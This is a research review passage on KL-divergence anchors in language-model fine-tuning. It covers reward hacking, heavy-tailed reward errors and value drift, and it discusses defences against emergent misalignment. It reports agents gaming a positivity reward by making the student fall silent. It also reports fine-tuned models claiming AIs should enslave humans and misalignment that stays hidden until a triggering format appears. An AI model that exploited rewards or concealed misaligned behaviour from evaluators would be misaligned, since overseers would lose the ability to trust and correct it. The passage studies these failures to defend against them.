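To test whether any of this happens in a real language model, Cohen and colleagues used the open base model Mixtral-8x7B. The model wrote the student's lines in a conversation with a teacher, and it also served as the reference policy for an agent that wrote the teacher's lines. After each student reply, a small classifier scored how positive it sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

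The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per nat of KL divergence. Once the agent found a strategy with high enough reward, the penalty became negligible by comparison, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. They therefore built a policy that could not exceed a set KL limit for the episode. They trained three agents with a limit of 20 nats and four with a limit of 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned to get much less reward than the others.

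The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and scores 0.5, and the student tends to go silent when the teacher does. The first silences were improbable under the reference model and used up much of the KL budget. After a few empty turns, the reference model predicted more of them, so continued silence added almost nothing to the divergence. The 20-nat agents also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the episode. The 10-nat budget was too small for that change, and those agents managed only partial silence.

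GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. It judged the base model better than the 10-nat agents in 84.7% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agents in 88.7%. It judged the 10-nat agents better than the 20-nat agents in 82.3%.

A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the reference does only once in about 22,000 episodes. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to an apologetic student. If they are right, the agent was more than 10 nats from the human conversations even though it stayed within 10 nats of the model that imitated them. This is possible because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. However, the conclusion rests on a guess about the training data rather than a measurement.

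When the researchers lengthened the episodes to 512 tokens without changing the total budget, the average divergence per token fell. But the share of empty teacher lines stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents. Behavior can therefore change completely even when the average divergence per token is low, and Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total instead.

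The experiment in "RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do" supports only part of the theory, as the paper acknowledges. It shows that a real imitator leaves probability on simple behavior and that reinforcement learning can exploit this. It does not confirm that high-reward behavior is simple *because* it maximizes reward, since silence would be simple under any reward function. The paper also acknowledges that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic and that current models are too weak for a direct test, but argues that a problem for an extremely careful reasoner should worry developers whose models are becoming more careful.

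### A reference that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL penalty but replacing the reference with a pessimistic imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed in 2022. The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models assigns to it. If three models give an action 5%, 1% and 0%, the pessimistic reference gives it 0%, and no policy with a finite penalty can perform it.

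When the plausible models disagree, these minimum probabilities add up to less than 1. The remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the people for help. It seldom asks in familiar situations, where the models largely agree, but asks often in new ones.

The guarantee assumes that the hypotheses include a correct model of the people and that the threshold for counting a model as plausible is low enough. With high probability, the correct model then stays in the set of plausible models at all times, so the pessimistic reference never gives an action more probability than the people themselves would. This makes KL(policy ‖ pessimistic reference) at least as large as KL(policy ‖ people). Developers can control the first divergence, and limiting it would also limit the second, which is the one they care about.

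The imitator asks for help less often as it gains experience, and the cubed probabilities of its asking add up to a finite total over infinite time. But no one can yet build it for a language model, because the exact version requires weighing every computable hypothesis about the people it imitates, and no one knows a tractable approximation. Cohen and colleagues suggest an ensemble of models might be a start, but hesitate to recommend one where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the ensemble might omit a plausible hypothesis that matters.

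In a LessWrong thread with the same title as the paper *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a reader objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do something the demonstrators could not. One reply was that anyone who can extend past rewards to a new case can probably do the same with past ideas of normal behavior. The response was that people can reward an outcome such as curing malaria even if they would not have taken the steps toward it themselves. Cohen and colleagues accept that their constraint could limit superhuman performance. In moral training, the same limit would apply to a model that is supposed to judge better than its annotators.

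Later work makes the agent pessimistic instead of the reference policy. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that receives rewards between 0 and 1 but considers a very large loss possible. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and much to lose. A trusted mentor takes over when the agent's expected future reward falls below a threshold, and mentors also act at random times, less often as time goes on. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor almost all the time, and that its own reward-seeking policy will not be the first to trigger a sufficiently simple new kind of event. The design needs no penalty for departing from a reference policy, but it builds on AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can run exactly.

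A more practical approach is to make the reward model pessimistic. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that a KL penalty greatly improved PPO with an ordinary reward model but made it worse with the pessimistic one. This suggests that the penalty helps largely by compensating for scores that are too high on unfamiliar responses. A moral reward model would need to lower its scores for the unfamiliar verdicts and arguments that it would otherwise overrate.

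### When the reward has extreme errors

An accurate reference does not remove the danger if the reward is badly wrong about rare responses. Kwa and colleagues treat the reward as the sum of a response's true quality and an error. They show that some policies can get unlimited reward while barely diverging from the reference, but this result depends on how quickly extreme rewards become rare.

Let T(s) be the probability that a response from the reference scores above s. The scores are heavy-tailed if e^(as) × T(s) grows without limit for every positive a, which means that T(s) falls more slowly than any exponential. To exploit such scores, a policy can raise the total share of responses above s to c/s, for some constant c, and otherwise keep the reference's proportions. The average score rises by about c or more, because a share of c/s now scores at least s. The divergence is roughly

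(c/s) × ln((c/s) / T(s)).

Suppose c = 10 and T(s) = 1/s³, which is heavy-tailed. At s = 1,000, the policy produces high-scoring responses 1% of the time and the divergence is about 0.15 nats. At s = 1,000,000, it produces them once in every 100,000 responses and the divergence is about 0.0003 nats. The average gain is at least about 10 points in both cases. With the light-tailed T(s) = e^(−s), the divergence would stay near 10 nats at both thresholds, so aiming for rarer and higher scores would not reduce it.

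If the extreme scores come from error, so does nearly all of this gain. Kwa and colleagues think this failure is not inevitable, but is more likely under a cap on divergence, where the policy can raise its score further only by making its rare exploits more extreme. With a fixed penalty per nat of divergence, they think it more likely that reward and divergence both keep rising.

Light tails help but are not sufficient. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty improves true quality without limit if quality and error are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and if quality has no upper limit. Independence is the doubtful condition. Suppose a judge makes errors only on answers of ordinary quality, and these errors average out to zero. The highest scores may then go almost entirely to ordinary answers with errors in their favor. Kwa and colleagues think such dependence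 could explain why true quality eventually declines in overoptimization experiments, even though open reward models look light-tailed.

Kwa and colleagues tested real reward models by scoring 30,000 random token sequences with each of two models, scoring 16,000 responses from a chat model, and searching for high-scoring strings. The larger model's scores on random sequences were ambiguous, while the other samples looked light-tailed. The tests measured scores rather than errors and covered a tiny part of the space of possible text. Kwa and colleagues still conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked so well.

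Developers can remove heavy tails by limiting the range of scores, but this can distort the reward in another way. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent that would have no reason to account for huge losses if its rewards were clipped. A moral judge that scores from 1 to 10 has a similar limitation if it must give a serious wrong and an atrocity the same score.

#### A penalty that reacts to rare exploits

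*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL divergence with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that react more strongly when a policy makes a response many times more likely than the reference does. The order-2 version is ln Σ P(y)² / Q(y), where P is the policy and Q is the reference. In the example with T(s) = 1/s³, it is about 11.5 at s = 1,000 and 18.4 at s = 1,000,000, so it rises as s grows, while KL divergence falls toward zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that capping a Rényi divergence of order above 1 limits the gain in reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores.

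In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues artificially made a reward model's scores heavy-tailed by raising them to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, and used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for true quality. With the KL penalty, the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, they usually rose and leveled off. Some of this added stability may come from a stronger penalty, because all runs used the same penalty weight (β = 1) and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence between the same policies. Zhang and colleagues also note that common reward models look light-tailed on familiar prompts.

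Replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence would not solve the problem with imitation. The proof for the reward-seeking twins bounds the ratio between the policy's and the reference's probabilities for every course of action, so the same bound of Δ × ln 2 applies to Rényi divergences of every order.

### An illustration with one new dilemma

The following case and its numbers are invented. During reinforcement learning, a model is asked whether a hospital may discard brain tissue that it grew from a dead patient's cells and that now shows signs of pain. Nothing similar appeared in the SFT examples. The annotators would disagree about the answer, but none would reply with only the slogan "Pain always means a right to life." The reference policy had no examples to learn this from, and it gives that reply once in 1,000 answers.

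If the reward model scores the slogan one point above every other answer and β is 0.1, the best policy gives the slogan about 96% of the time, with a divergence of 6.4 nats from the reference. If the user then asks follow-up questions, the reference may also predict similar answers because the slogan is already in the conversation. The policy could then keep repeating the slogan while adding little to the KL penalty.

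A pessimistic reference would instead give each answer the lowest probability that any plausible model of the annotators gives it. Suppose one model gives "permissible" 60%, "not permissible" 40% and the slogan zero, while another gives 30%, 69% and 1%. The reference would then give them 30%, 40% and zero, and the remaining 30% of cases would go to the annotators. A policy regularized toward this reference could not produce the slogan, however high its score.

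Suppose instead that the reward model has a heavy-tailed error. It scores one garbled answer 5,000 points above the rest, and the reference writes that answer once in a million times. A policy that gives it once in 500 replies gains 10 points on average and diverges from the reference by only 0.013 nats. A developer who reads 100 sampled replies has an 82% chance of seeing nothing unusual, but would notice the slogan within a few. Limiting scores to a range of 1 to 10 would cut the gain at that frequency to at most 0.018 points, but that still exceeds the penalty of about 0.0013 points with β = 0.1, so training would still favor the garbled answer. The slogan needs an advantage of only one point, so the limit would not stop it either.

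## Experiments that track a model's expressed values during training

A KL penalty can leave room for a model to reverse its moral conclusions. Researchers can check how often this happens by asking a model the same questions at many points during training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did this with contested issues such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. They found that SFT largely determined the models' stances, and that PPO with a KL penalty then left some models' stances almost unchanged. They attribute this stability to the penalty, but their figures only partly fit that explanation.

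### Measuring a model's stance

Bhatia and colleagues started from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts by people in 75 countries. They dropped factual questions, such as what the current immigration rate is, and kept 550 others, 50 on each of 11 topics. Each checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Averaging these probabilities gives the model's stance on each topic, such as 60% support, 30% neutral and 10% oppose. Drift is the change in one of these shares between two checkpoints, so a drift of +0.10 means the share rose by ten percentage points.

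Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o's labels on 92% of them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o in 93% of 25,000 cases.

This measure roughly captures the model's verdict regardless of wording, whereas KL divergence also depends on wording. However, the neutral label covers both refusals and balanced discussions, and the labels fit some topics poorly. When the researchers trained one model to prefer answers that oppose racism, the share of its answers labeled as supporting racism rose by 0.18. This increase probably reflects a problem with the label more than a change in the model's values.

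### How supervised fine-tuning set the stances

Bhatia and colleagues started with four base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions: Llama-3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen-3 with 4 and 8 billion. They fine-tuned them on one of two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and a chatbot, and Alpaca contains about 52,000 tasks and answers that an older OpenAI model generated. Developers normally use these datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them values.

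Early in training, the models' stances moved toward those in the data. Of the WildChat examples that resembled the survey questions, 72.3% were neutral, while 67% of the matching Alpaca examples were supportive. Training on WildChat raised the neutral share of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's answers on immigration by 0.38, a level it reached within the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca raised the supportive share by 0.15 and left the neutral share almost unchanged.

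Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of WildChat's neutral examples and found that 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced answers. A model that learns from them may learn to avoid moral questions rather than weigh both sides.

When the SFT model is the reference policy, the KL penalty preserves whatever stances were in the SFT data. A penalty toward the WildChat model would preserve its tendency to decline to take sides, and one toward the Alpaca model would preserve its tendency to agree. Bhatia and colleagues also cite a 2026 blog post by Engels, Conmy and colleagues, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, as a sign that SFT has a similar influence on safety behavior. If so, the choice of SFT data may affect a model's values more than the strength of the KL penalty does.

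### Ordinary preference data gives little reason to change

Bhatia and colleagues then continued training with PPO, DPO and simple preference optimization (SimPO). SimPO has no reference policy. It trains the model to give preferred answers a higher average log-probability per token than rejected ones, by a set margin.

Preference training on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, two common datasets, mostly left stances close to those of the SFT model. The paper describes the drift as minimal, although in the UltraFeedback runs, support for action on climate change rose by 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO, compared with 0.01 under DPO.

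This stability is weak evidence that the KL anchor works, because the training data put little pressure on the model's stances. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers took similar stances and differed in length, tone or style. The model's stance on immigration would probably have changed little even without the anchor.

### A test with deliberately opposed answers

To create a stronger training signal, Bhatia and colleagues took 9,453 prompts from the two preference datasets and had a larger Qwen model write two answers to each, one supporting a position and one opposing it. The supporting answer was always the preferred one in one condition, and the opposing answer was in the other.

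The results for immigration look like strong evidence for the KL penalty. In the Llama model trained on WildChat, PPO left the share of supportive answers unchanged (0.00) when the data favored support. When the data favored opposition, PPO lowered the supportive share by 0.02, although the opposing share rose by 0.08. DPO raised the supportive share by 0.53 when the data favored support and the opposing share by 0.46 when the data favored opposition.

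The pattern is less clear across the other topics and models. The table averages the paper's results over all 11 topics, and each of the last four columns shows the change in the share of answers that took the favored stance.

| Method | Anchor | Learning rate | WildChat model, support favored | WildChat model, opposition favored | Alpaca model, support favored | Alpaca model, opposition favored |
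|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.36 |
| DPO | reference in the loss, β = 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | +0.42 | +0.49 | +0.11 | +0.27 |
| SimPO | none | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | +0.17 | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.02 |

The paper reports identical drift figures for the Llama and Qwen models trained on Alpaca. This is probably a copying error, so the last two columns may describe either model.

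Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to its KL term, and their best evidence is a separate experiment in which they varied β, the weight on that term. In the Llama model trained on WildChat, the share of supportive responses stayed close to its starting level on three topics when β was large and drifted more when β was smaller. Because the experiment compares runs of the same method, it supports the claim that a strong enough KL penalty can keep a model's stance from shifting.

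The KL penalty may not explain the difference between PPO and the other methods. If it did, SimPO, which has no reference policy, should have drifted more than PPO, but it did so in only one of the four conditions. PPO also moved the Alpaca model a long way toward opposition, even though the paper lists only one standard KL coefficient. On immigration, the opposing share rose by 0.37 under PPO and by 0.26 under DPO.

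The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is another possible explanation. DPO's rate was twenty times that of PPO and SimPO, and DPO moved the WildChat model far more than either. The length of training may matter too. UltraFeedback has about six times as many examples as the synthetic dataset, and PPO raised support for climate action by 0.20 on UltraFeedback, compared with 0.05 on the synthetic pairs that favored support.

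The KL penalty was also probably too small to have held the stances still by itself. At β = 0.05, a 54% preference for a stance is enough for the optimal policy to raise it from 5% to 50%. A reward model that had learned the sharp contrast in the synthetic pairs should show a much stronger preference. The PPO runs that barely moved were therefore probably far from the optimal policy, either because training was too slow or too short, or because the reward model did not separate the stances in the answers the policy actually wrote.

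Bhatia and colleagues attribute SimPO's modest drift to its margin, because training changes the model less once the preferred answer is far enough ahead of the rejected one. But they also found that varying the margin hardly affected the drift. If the margin limited the drift, a larger margin should have let the model drift further.

DPO's objective includes a reference policy, but that does not guarantee stability. According to the paper, DPO moved models only partway toward stances that the SFT model rarely took. On abortion, however, it raised the share of opposing answers by 0.90 in the Llama model trained on WildChat. By the bound on changing a verdict's probability, a shift of that size requires an average divergence of at least 2.3 nats between the answers sampled before and after training. A future experiment could separate the anchor's effect from that of the training settings by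 running one method with and without the KL term and measuring the divergence alongside the stances.

#### The direction of β in DPO

Bhatia and colleagues write that a smaller β keeps a DPO model closer to its reference, and they report that their experiments confirm this. The usual reading, which follows from the DPO loss, is that a larger β keeps the model closer.

For each pair, that loss is −ln σ(βg), where σ is the logistic function and g is how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one. If labelers prefer one answer 95% of the time, the average loss is smallest when g = 2.94/β. That is 2.94 nats for β = 1 and 29.4 nats for β = 0.1, so a fully trained model moves further when β is small.

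The pattern can reverse in a short run. At the start g is zero, and the loss falls at a rate of β/2 as g increases, so plain gradient descent takes larger first steps when β is larger. The synthetic data could prolong this phase, because the preferred response always takes the same stance and no finite g minimizes the loss. However, common optimizers such as Adam rescale the gradients and would remove much of this early difference, so the explanation is uncertain. The result is a poor reason to lower β in the hope of keeping a DPO model closer to its original moral views.

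### Training moral positions directly

Bhatia and colleagues mostly studied political and social opinions. Two other studies rewarded models for following particular moral values or theories, but neither shows how much a KL penalty contributed.

In the earlier of the two, *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation* (2024), Dognin, Rios and colleagues used PPO to train five copies of a 12-billion-parameter chat model, one each for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A classifier trained on people's moral annotations supplied the reward for each value. On 5,000 unseen questions, the classifiers' scores rose from 74.7% to 96.7% for care and from 85.2% to 92.4% for fairness. Scores for the other three values also rose.

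Dognin and colleagues write that a KL term "can be added" to prevent the model from exploiting the reward, but do not say whether they used one. They scored each copy only on the value it was trained on, so their figures cannot show whether the care model became less fair or less loyal. They also used the same classifiers for rewards and scoring, so a model that had learned to exploit a classifier's mistakes would look just as successful as one that had learned the value.

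*MoralReason* (An and Du, 2026) used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model toward utilitarian, deontological or virtue ethics. Each dilemma offered two actions, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had labeled in advance which one each theory favored. In one dilemma, a soldier can kill a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. The utilitarian label is to kill him, and the other two labels are to refuse. The model received 3 points for choosing the action labeled for its target theory and −1 for choosing the other, plus up to 2 points for using words associated with that theory.

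An and Du trained models on 119 dilemmas on which utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics disagreed, and tested them on 50 others. Each model's alignment scores for the three theories add up to 1. The starting model scored 0.586 for virtue ethics and 0.207 for each of the other two. Utilitarian training raised the utilitarian score to 0.964 and lowered the deontological and virtue scores to 0.014 and 0.022. Deontological training raised the deontological score to 0.657, but the score declined after step 75 of 150. Virtue ethics training never raised the virtue score above its starting value.

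Some of the change in the scores of theories not being trained comes from how the scores are measured. The scores add up to 1, so if one rises, the others must fall in total. With only two actions to choose from, a utilitarian choice on these dilemmas also always goes against at least one other theory. But the fixed total cannot explain why the deontological run reversed the order of the two theories it was not training. The virtue score fell from 0.586 to 0.079, while the utilitarian score rose from 0.207 to 0.265.

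The normalization also exaggerates small differences. An and Du compute a raw score between 0 and 1 for each theory, then divide the scores by a temperature and apply an exponential function. Final scores of 0.964 and 0.014 are possible only if the temperature is below about 0.24. Below that temperature, the starting model's apparent preference for virtue ethics corresponds to a raw-score gap of at most 0.25.

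An and Du list their main training settings but give no KL coefficient. Since some developers drop the KL term from GRPO, we can't tell from their results whether a KL anchor was in place when the moral shift happened. Neither study tests a KL anchor over several rounds of moral fine-tuning, and Bhatia and colleagues varied β in only one stage of preference training.

### Whether a stronger anchor preserves other behavior

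The clearest evidence on this question comes from models trained on mathematics or programming. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four chat models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on these tasks and then tested 15 kinds of behavior, including refusing harmful requests, stereotyping, agreeing with users' opinions and keeping a consistent position when a question is reworded.

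The researchers added a KL penalty to SFT in two of the models and compared several values of β. The table shows how far scores moved from their starting values across 112 combinations of model, task and test. A change counts as "shifted" if a statistical test shows that it is larger than five percentage points, and as "equivalent" if a test shows that it is smaller.

| β | Average change (percentage points) | Shifted | Equivalent | Unclear |
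|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 | 33 | 47 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 | 30 | 49 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 | 27 | 35 | 50 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 | 13 | 46 | 53 |

The strongest penalty cut the average change by about half, even though it applied only to mathematics and programming examples and most of the tests concerned other subjects. The anchor can therefore have some effect on prompts outside the training set. These experiments did not test whether an anchor on one set of moral questions would protect judgments on another.

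Elcock and colleagues also found signs that the penalty preserved some of the model's internal features. They measured the distance between a model's internal activations on prompts it should refuse and on prompts it should answer. In one model trained on mathematics, this distance was 87% of its original value with a penalty of β = 0.05 and 92% with a stronger penalty.

A stronger anchor also undid some improvements, because it pulled the models back toward their starting behavior whether a change was good or bad. In moral fine-tuning, a small change in test scores is therefore a success only if the model's earlier judgments were worth keeping.

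The coefficient alone does not predict how much a model will drift. GRPO with β = 0.005 changed scores by an average of 1.53 points across the four models, compared with 4.96 for SFT without a penalty. The two methods have different losses, so their coefficients are not directly comparable. GRPO also trains on the model's own answers, to which the reference policy already assigns fairly high probability, while SFT trains on answers from elsewhere. Elcock and colleagues used only one KL setting for GRPO, so they cannot tell how much of its stability came from the penalty. They also trained each configuration only once, so small differences are uncertain.

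#### When more divergence went with better behavior

Elcock and colleagues compared coefficients, but the same coefficient can lead to different divergences. In *SAFE-DRIFT*, Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026) measured divergence alongside changes in behavior. Their method chooses fine-tuning examples that should improve a target skill while keeping the model's answers to a separate set of reference prompts close to the original model's. It limits KL(original ‖ trained) on those prompts, whereas the usual penalty uses KL(trained ‖ original). It uses the model's gradients to predict how much each example would add to this divergence.

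In one experiment, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions and used tests of social bias and truthfulness as the reference. Their method of choosing examples reduced the truthfulness score by 0.038, compared with 0.062 to 0.083 for four other methods. But it also improved medical accuracy less, by 0.015 compared with 0.021 to 0.039. Damage to the reference behavior tended to increase with the budget, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

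Another experiment used empathetic conversations as training data and school mathematics as the reference. Here the correlation was −0.74, so larger budgets went with better reference behavior. In both experiments, the predicted divergence correlated with the measured KL divergence (0.97 and 0.67). A larger divergence can therefore accompany either damage or improvement, depending on what the model learns.

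Jung and colleagues also tried adding a KL penalty on the reference prompts to two of the other selection methods. The penalty reduced the divergence but generally lowered accuracy on the target task. A developer training a model's moral judgments could similarly apply the penalty to a fixed set of questions whose verdicts should not change, while training on others. This would make the anchor more selective, but Jung and colleagues warn that a reference set may miss some of the behavior a developer wants to preserve, in which case the measured drift would understate the actual drift. They also caution that their method assumes small updates, and this assumption may not hold in reinforcement learning, where a model can move much further from its starting point.

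## Experiments in which narrow harmful training spreads

A developer who trains a model on one moral topic also needs to know what happens to its answers on topics the training data never mention. Studies of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples leads to broad harmful behavior, provide an extreme test. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained security flaws. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, but it also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Some claimed that AIs should enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions, and training on secure code did not produce a similar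 effect.

The usual KL penalty is not computed on the questions to which the damage from narrow harmful training spreads, so it can prevent that spread only through the parameters that all prompts share.

### An anchor computed on the harmful examples

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, looked for defenses that a company could apply when customers fine-tune its models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter chat model, on four harmful datasets, one of insecure code and three of subtly harmful advice on law, medicine and security. The training loss was the usual imitation loss plus β times the KL divergence between the trained model and the original, with β = 0.1. They computed this divergence on the harmful examples, so the model saw no safe examples and none of the test questions during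 training.

Each trained model then answered eight open-ended questions in three formats. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The researchers also asked 30 held-out questions from each training domain to see how well the model had learned the narrow harmful task. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

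| Training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, KL penalty | Training domain, no penalty | Training domain, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.01 | 0.38 | 51.60 | 25.69 |
| Legal | 25.29 | 2.21 | 22.73 | 8.73 |
| Medical | 19.75 | 1.58 | 51.73 | 35.77 |
| Security | 26.25 | 2.04 | 16.83 | 6.57 |

The penalty cut broad misalignment by 90% to 92% on every dataset. It also reduced narrow learning by 31% (medical) to 62% (legal). A version with 32 billion parameters showed a similar pattern, although broad misalignment after legal training was still 5.83%, down from 40.83%.

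The results for weaker penalties suggest that the penalty did more than slow learning and delay the broad damage. With β = 0.03, the model trained on code gave misaligned answers to 50% of the coding questions, almost as many as without a penalty, but its rate on general questions was only 0.54%. For medical advice, the same penalty halved broad misalignment without reducing the narrow rate. The separation between narrow and broad misalignment was much weaker for legal advice. With β = 0.3, the models learned little of the harmful task in any domain.

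Each of these figures comes from a single run, and the paper gives two results for legal training with β = 0.1, 2.21% and 2.96%. Kaczér and colleagues chose this β partly because it had reduced misalignment by more than 90% on these datasets, so the consistent reductions are less impressive than they look. They repeated some of the scoring with GPT-4o and found the same ranking of methods, though the absolute scores could shift.

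The scoring rule can also understate the penalty's effect, because an incoherent answer never counts as misaligned. After security training, 44% of answers in the training domain were incoherent without the penalty and 3% with it. Among coherent answers, the misaligned share fell from about 30% without the penalty to 7% with it. The penalty therefore interfered with the narrow task more than the table shows.

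In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation of how a penalty on legal advice can change answers to questions about wishes or dinner parties. They compared models' internal activations before and after narrow fine-tuning and found that the changes on training prompts and on evaluation prompts overlapped moderately or highly. If both sets of answers depend on similar internal changes, a penalty that limits those changes on one set will also limit them on the other.

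### New arithmetic and a new language

A defense is less useful if it also blocks harmless learning. Kaczér and colleagues tested for this with arithmetic problems in which the operators had new meanings. In the first altered version, for example, the plus and multiplication signs swapped meanings, so (4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2 came to 8 instead of 10. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three altered versions. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed at 0% to 1%, the same as before training. The penalty did no harm when the operators kept their usual meanings.

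The stated β seems too low to explain such a complete failure by itself. If the reference gives the newly correct token a probability of one in a million, the model that minimizes the combined loss with β = 0.1 would still give that token a probability of about 69% if the penalty is KL(policy ‖ reference), and about 91% if it is KL(reference ‖ policy). The trained model must have stopped well short of this. Perhaps one pass through the data was not enough, or the code gave the penalty more weight than the formula indicates. In either case, the same β could have quite different effects in another training setup.

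A question-answering task in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, gave a different result. The model scored 0% before fine-tuning, 41.6% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 44.6% after fine-tuning with the KL penalty. Repeated runs of ordinary fine-tuning averaged 40.7% with little variation, but the researchers did not report repeated runs with the KL penalty, so its small advantage is uncertain.

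The penalty therefore does not block all learning of unfamiliar material. One plausible explanation is that the Faroese answers are extracts from a passage in the prompt, while the new arithmetic contradicts what the reference confidently predicts. If so, correcting a moral verdict that the reference confidently predicts would be more like teaching the new arithmetic.

### Mixing in safe examples

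Kaczér and colleagues preferred a different defense, which adds harmless examples to the training data. They scored each candidate example by how much worse deliberately misaligned models predicted its answer than an aligned model did, then kept the highest-scoring examples and removed refusals. Adding 5% of such data lowered broad misalignment to between 0.30% and 1.48%, slightly better than the KL penalty on all four datasets. The models still learned the narrow tasks and the altered arithmetic.

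Adding data was not consistently better than the KL penalty, however. Between 11% and 15% of answers to general questions were incoherent in models trained with added data, compared with at most 2.3% under the penalty. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the penalty also gave lower broad misalignment on three of the four datasets. After medical training, for example, the rate was 2.50% with the penalty and 7.89% with 5% added data. Raising the share of added data to 50% lowered the rate to 0.42%.

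Mixing in ordinary data can also hide misalignment without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. But the rate rose to 25.0% when the instructions asked for answers as a Python string, a format that resembled the harmful training data. With only 20% insecure code, the rate under the same instructions was still 22.3%. They did not test KL penalties, which could leave similar hidden behavior. Tests of an anchored model should therefore include questions that resemble its training data in subject or format.

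In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven defenses and found less support for mixing. Adding a limited set of alignment data to the training mixture was not enough to prevent misalignment, while a KL penalty computed on that data outperformed more sophisticated methods. The two studies differ in which safe examples they used and where they applied the penalty, and those choices may matter as much as the choice between a penalty and extra data. Imitating a safe answer teaches the model one text, which it may learn without keeping the rest of its behavior. A KL penalty on the same answer also preserves the probabilities of the words the original model might have written instead.

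### How a penalty on other topics kept the damage narrow

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, used a KL term to study why narrow harmful training leads to broad misalignment. They wanted a model that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally, to compare with a broadly misaligned one.

Ordinary training did not produce a model that gave bad medical advice without also being broadly misaligned. In an early version of the experiment, a model trained on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Adding good advice on other subjects to the training data did not separate the two behaviors. The broad misalignment disappeared only when the researchers diluted the bad advice to a ratio of 1 to 12, and at that ratio the model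 gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

The researchers kept the harmful behavior from spreading by adding a KL penalty on questions from other fields, such as finance. GPT-4o turned each medical example into a parallel one in another field, and the penalty kept the trained model's predictions on those answers close to the original model's. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. Those questions were broader than the advice used to compute the penalty, so the protection again extended beyond the penalized text.

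Much of the difference from Kaczér and colleagues' results comes from where the penalty was applied. They penalized the model on the same text it was trained to imitate, so the penalty worked against learning that text. Soligo and colleagues did not apply the penalty to the medical examples, so the model could learn them fully. In moral fine-tuning, the usual penalty on the training prompts would likewise limit the intended change as well as the side effects.

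With a weaker penalty, some models gave no misaligned answers on the test questions but became broadly misaligned when the researchers enlarged the parameter change from training. These models had learned to be broadly misaligned, and the penalty had only kept the effect too small to show up in their test answers. With a stronger penalty, enlarging the change did not make the models broadly misaligned.

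#### Why broad misalignment was easier to learn

Soligo and colleagues then compared the efficiency and stability of the narrow and broad models. To test efficiency, they rescaled each model's learned parameter change to different sizes and measured the loss on the medical training data. The broad model reached a lower loss with a smaller change. To test stability, they replaced part of the learned change with random noise in an unrelated direction, and the loss rose faster for the narrow model.

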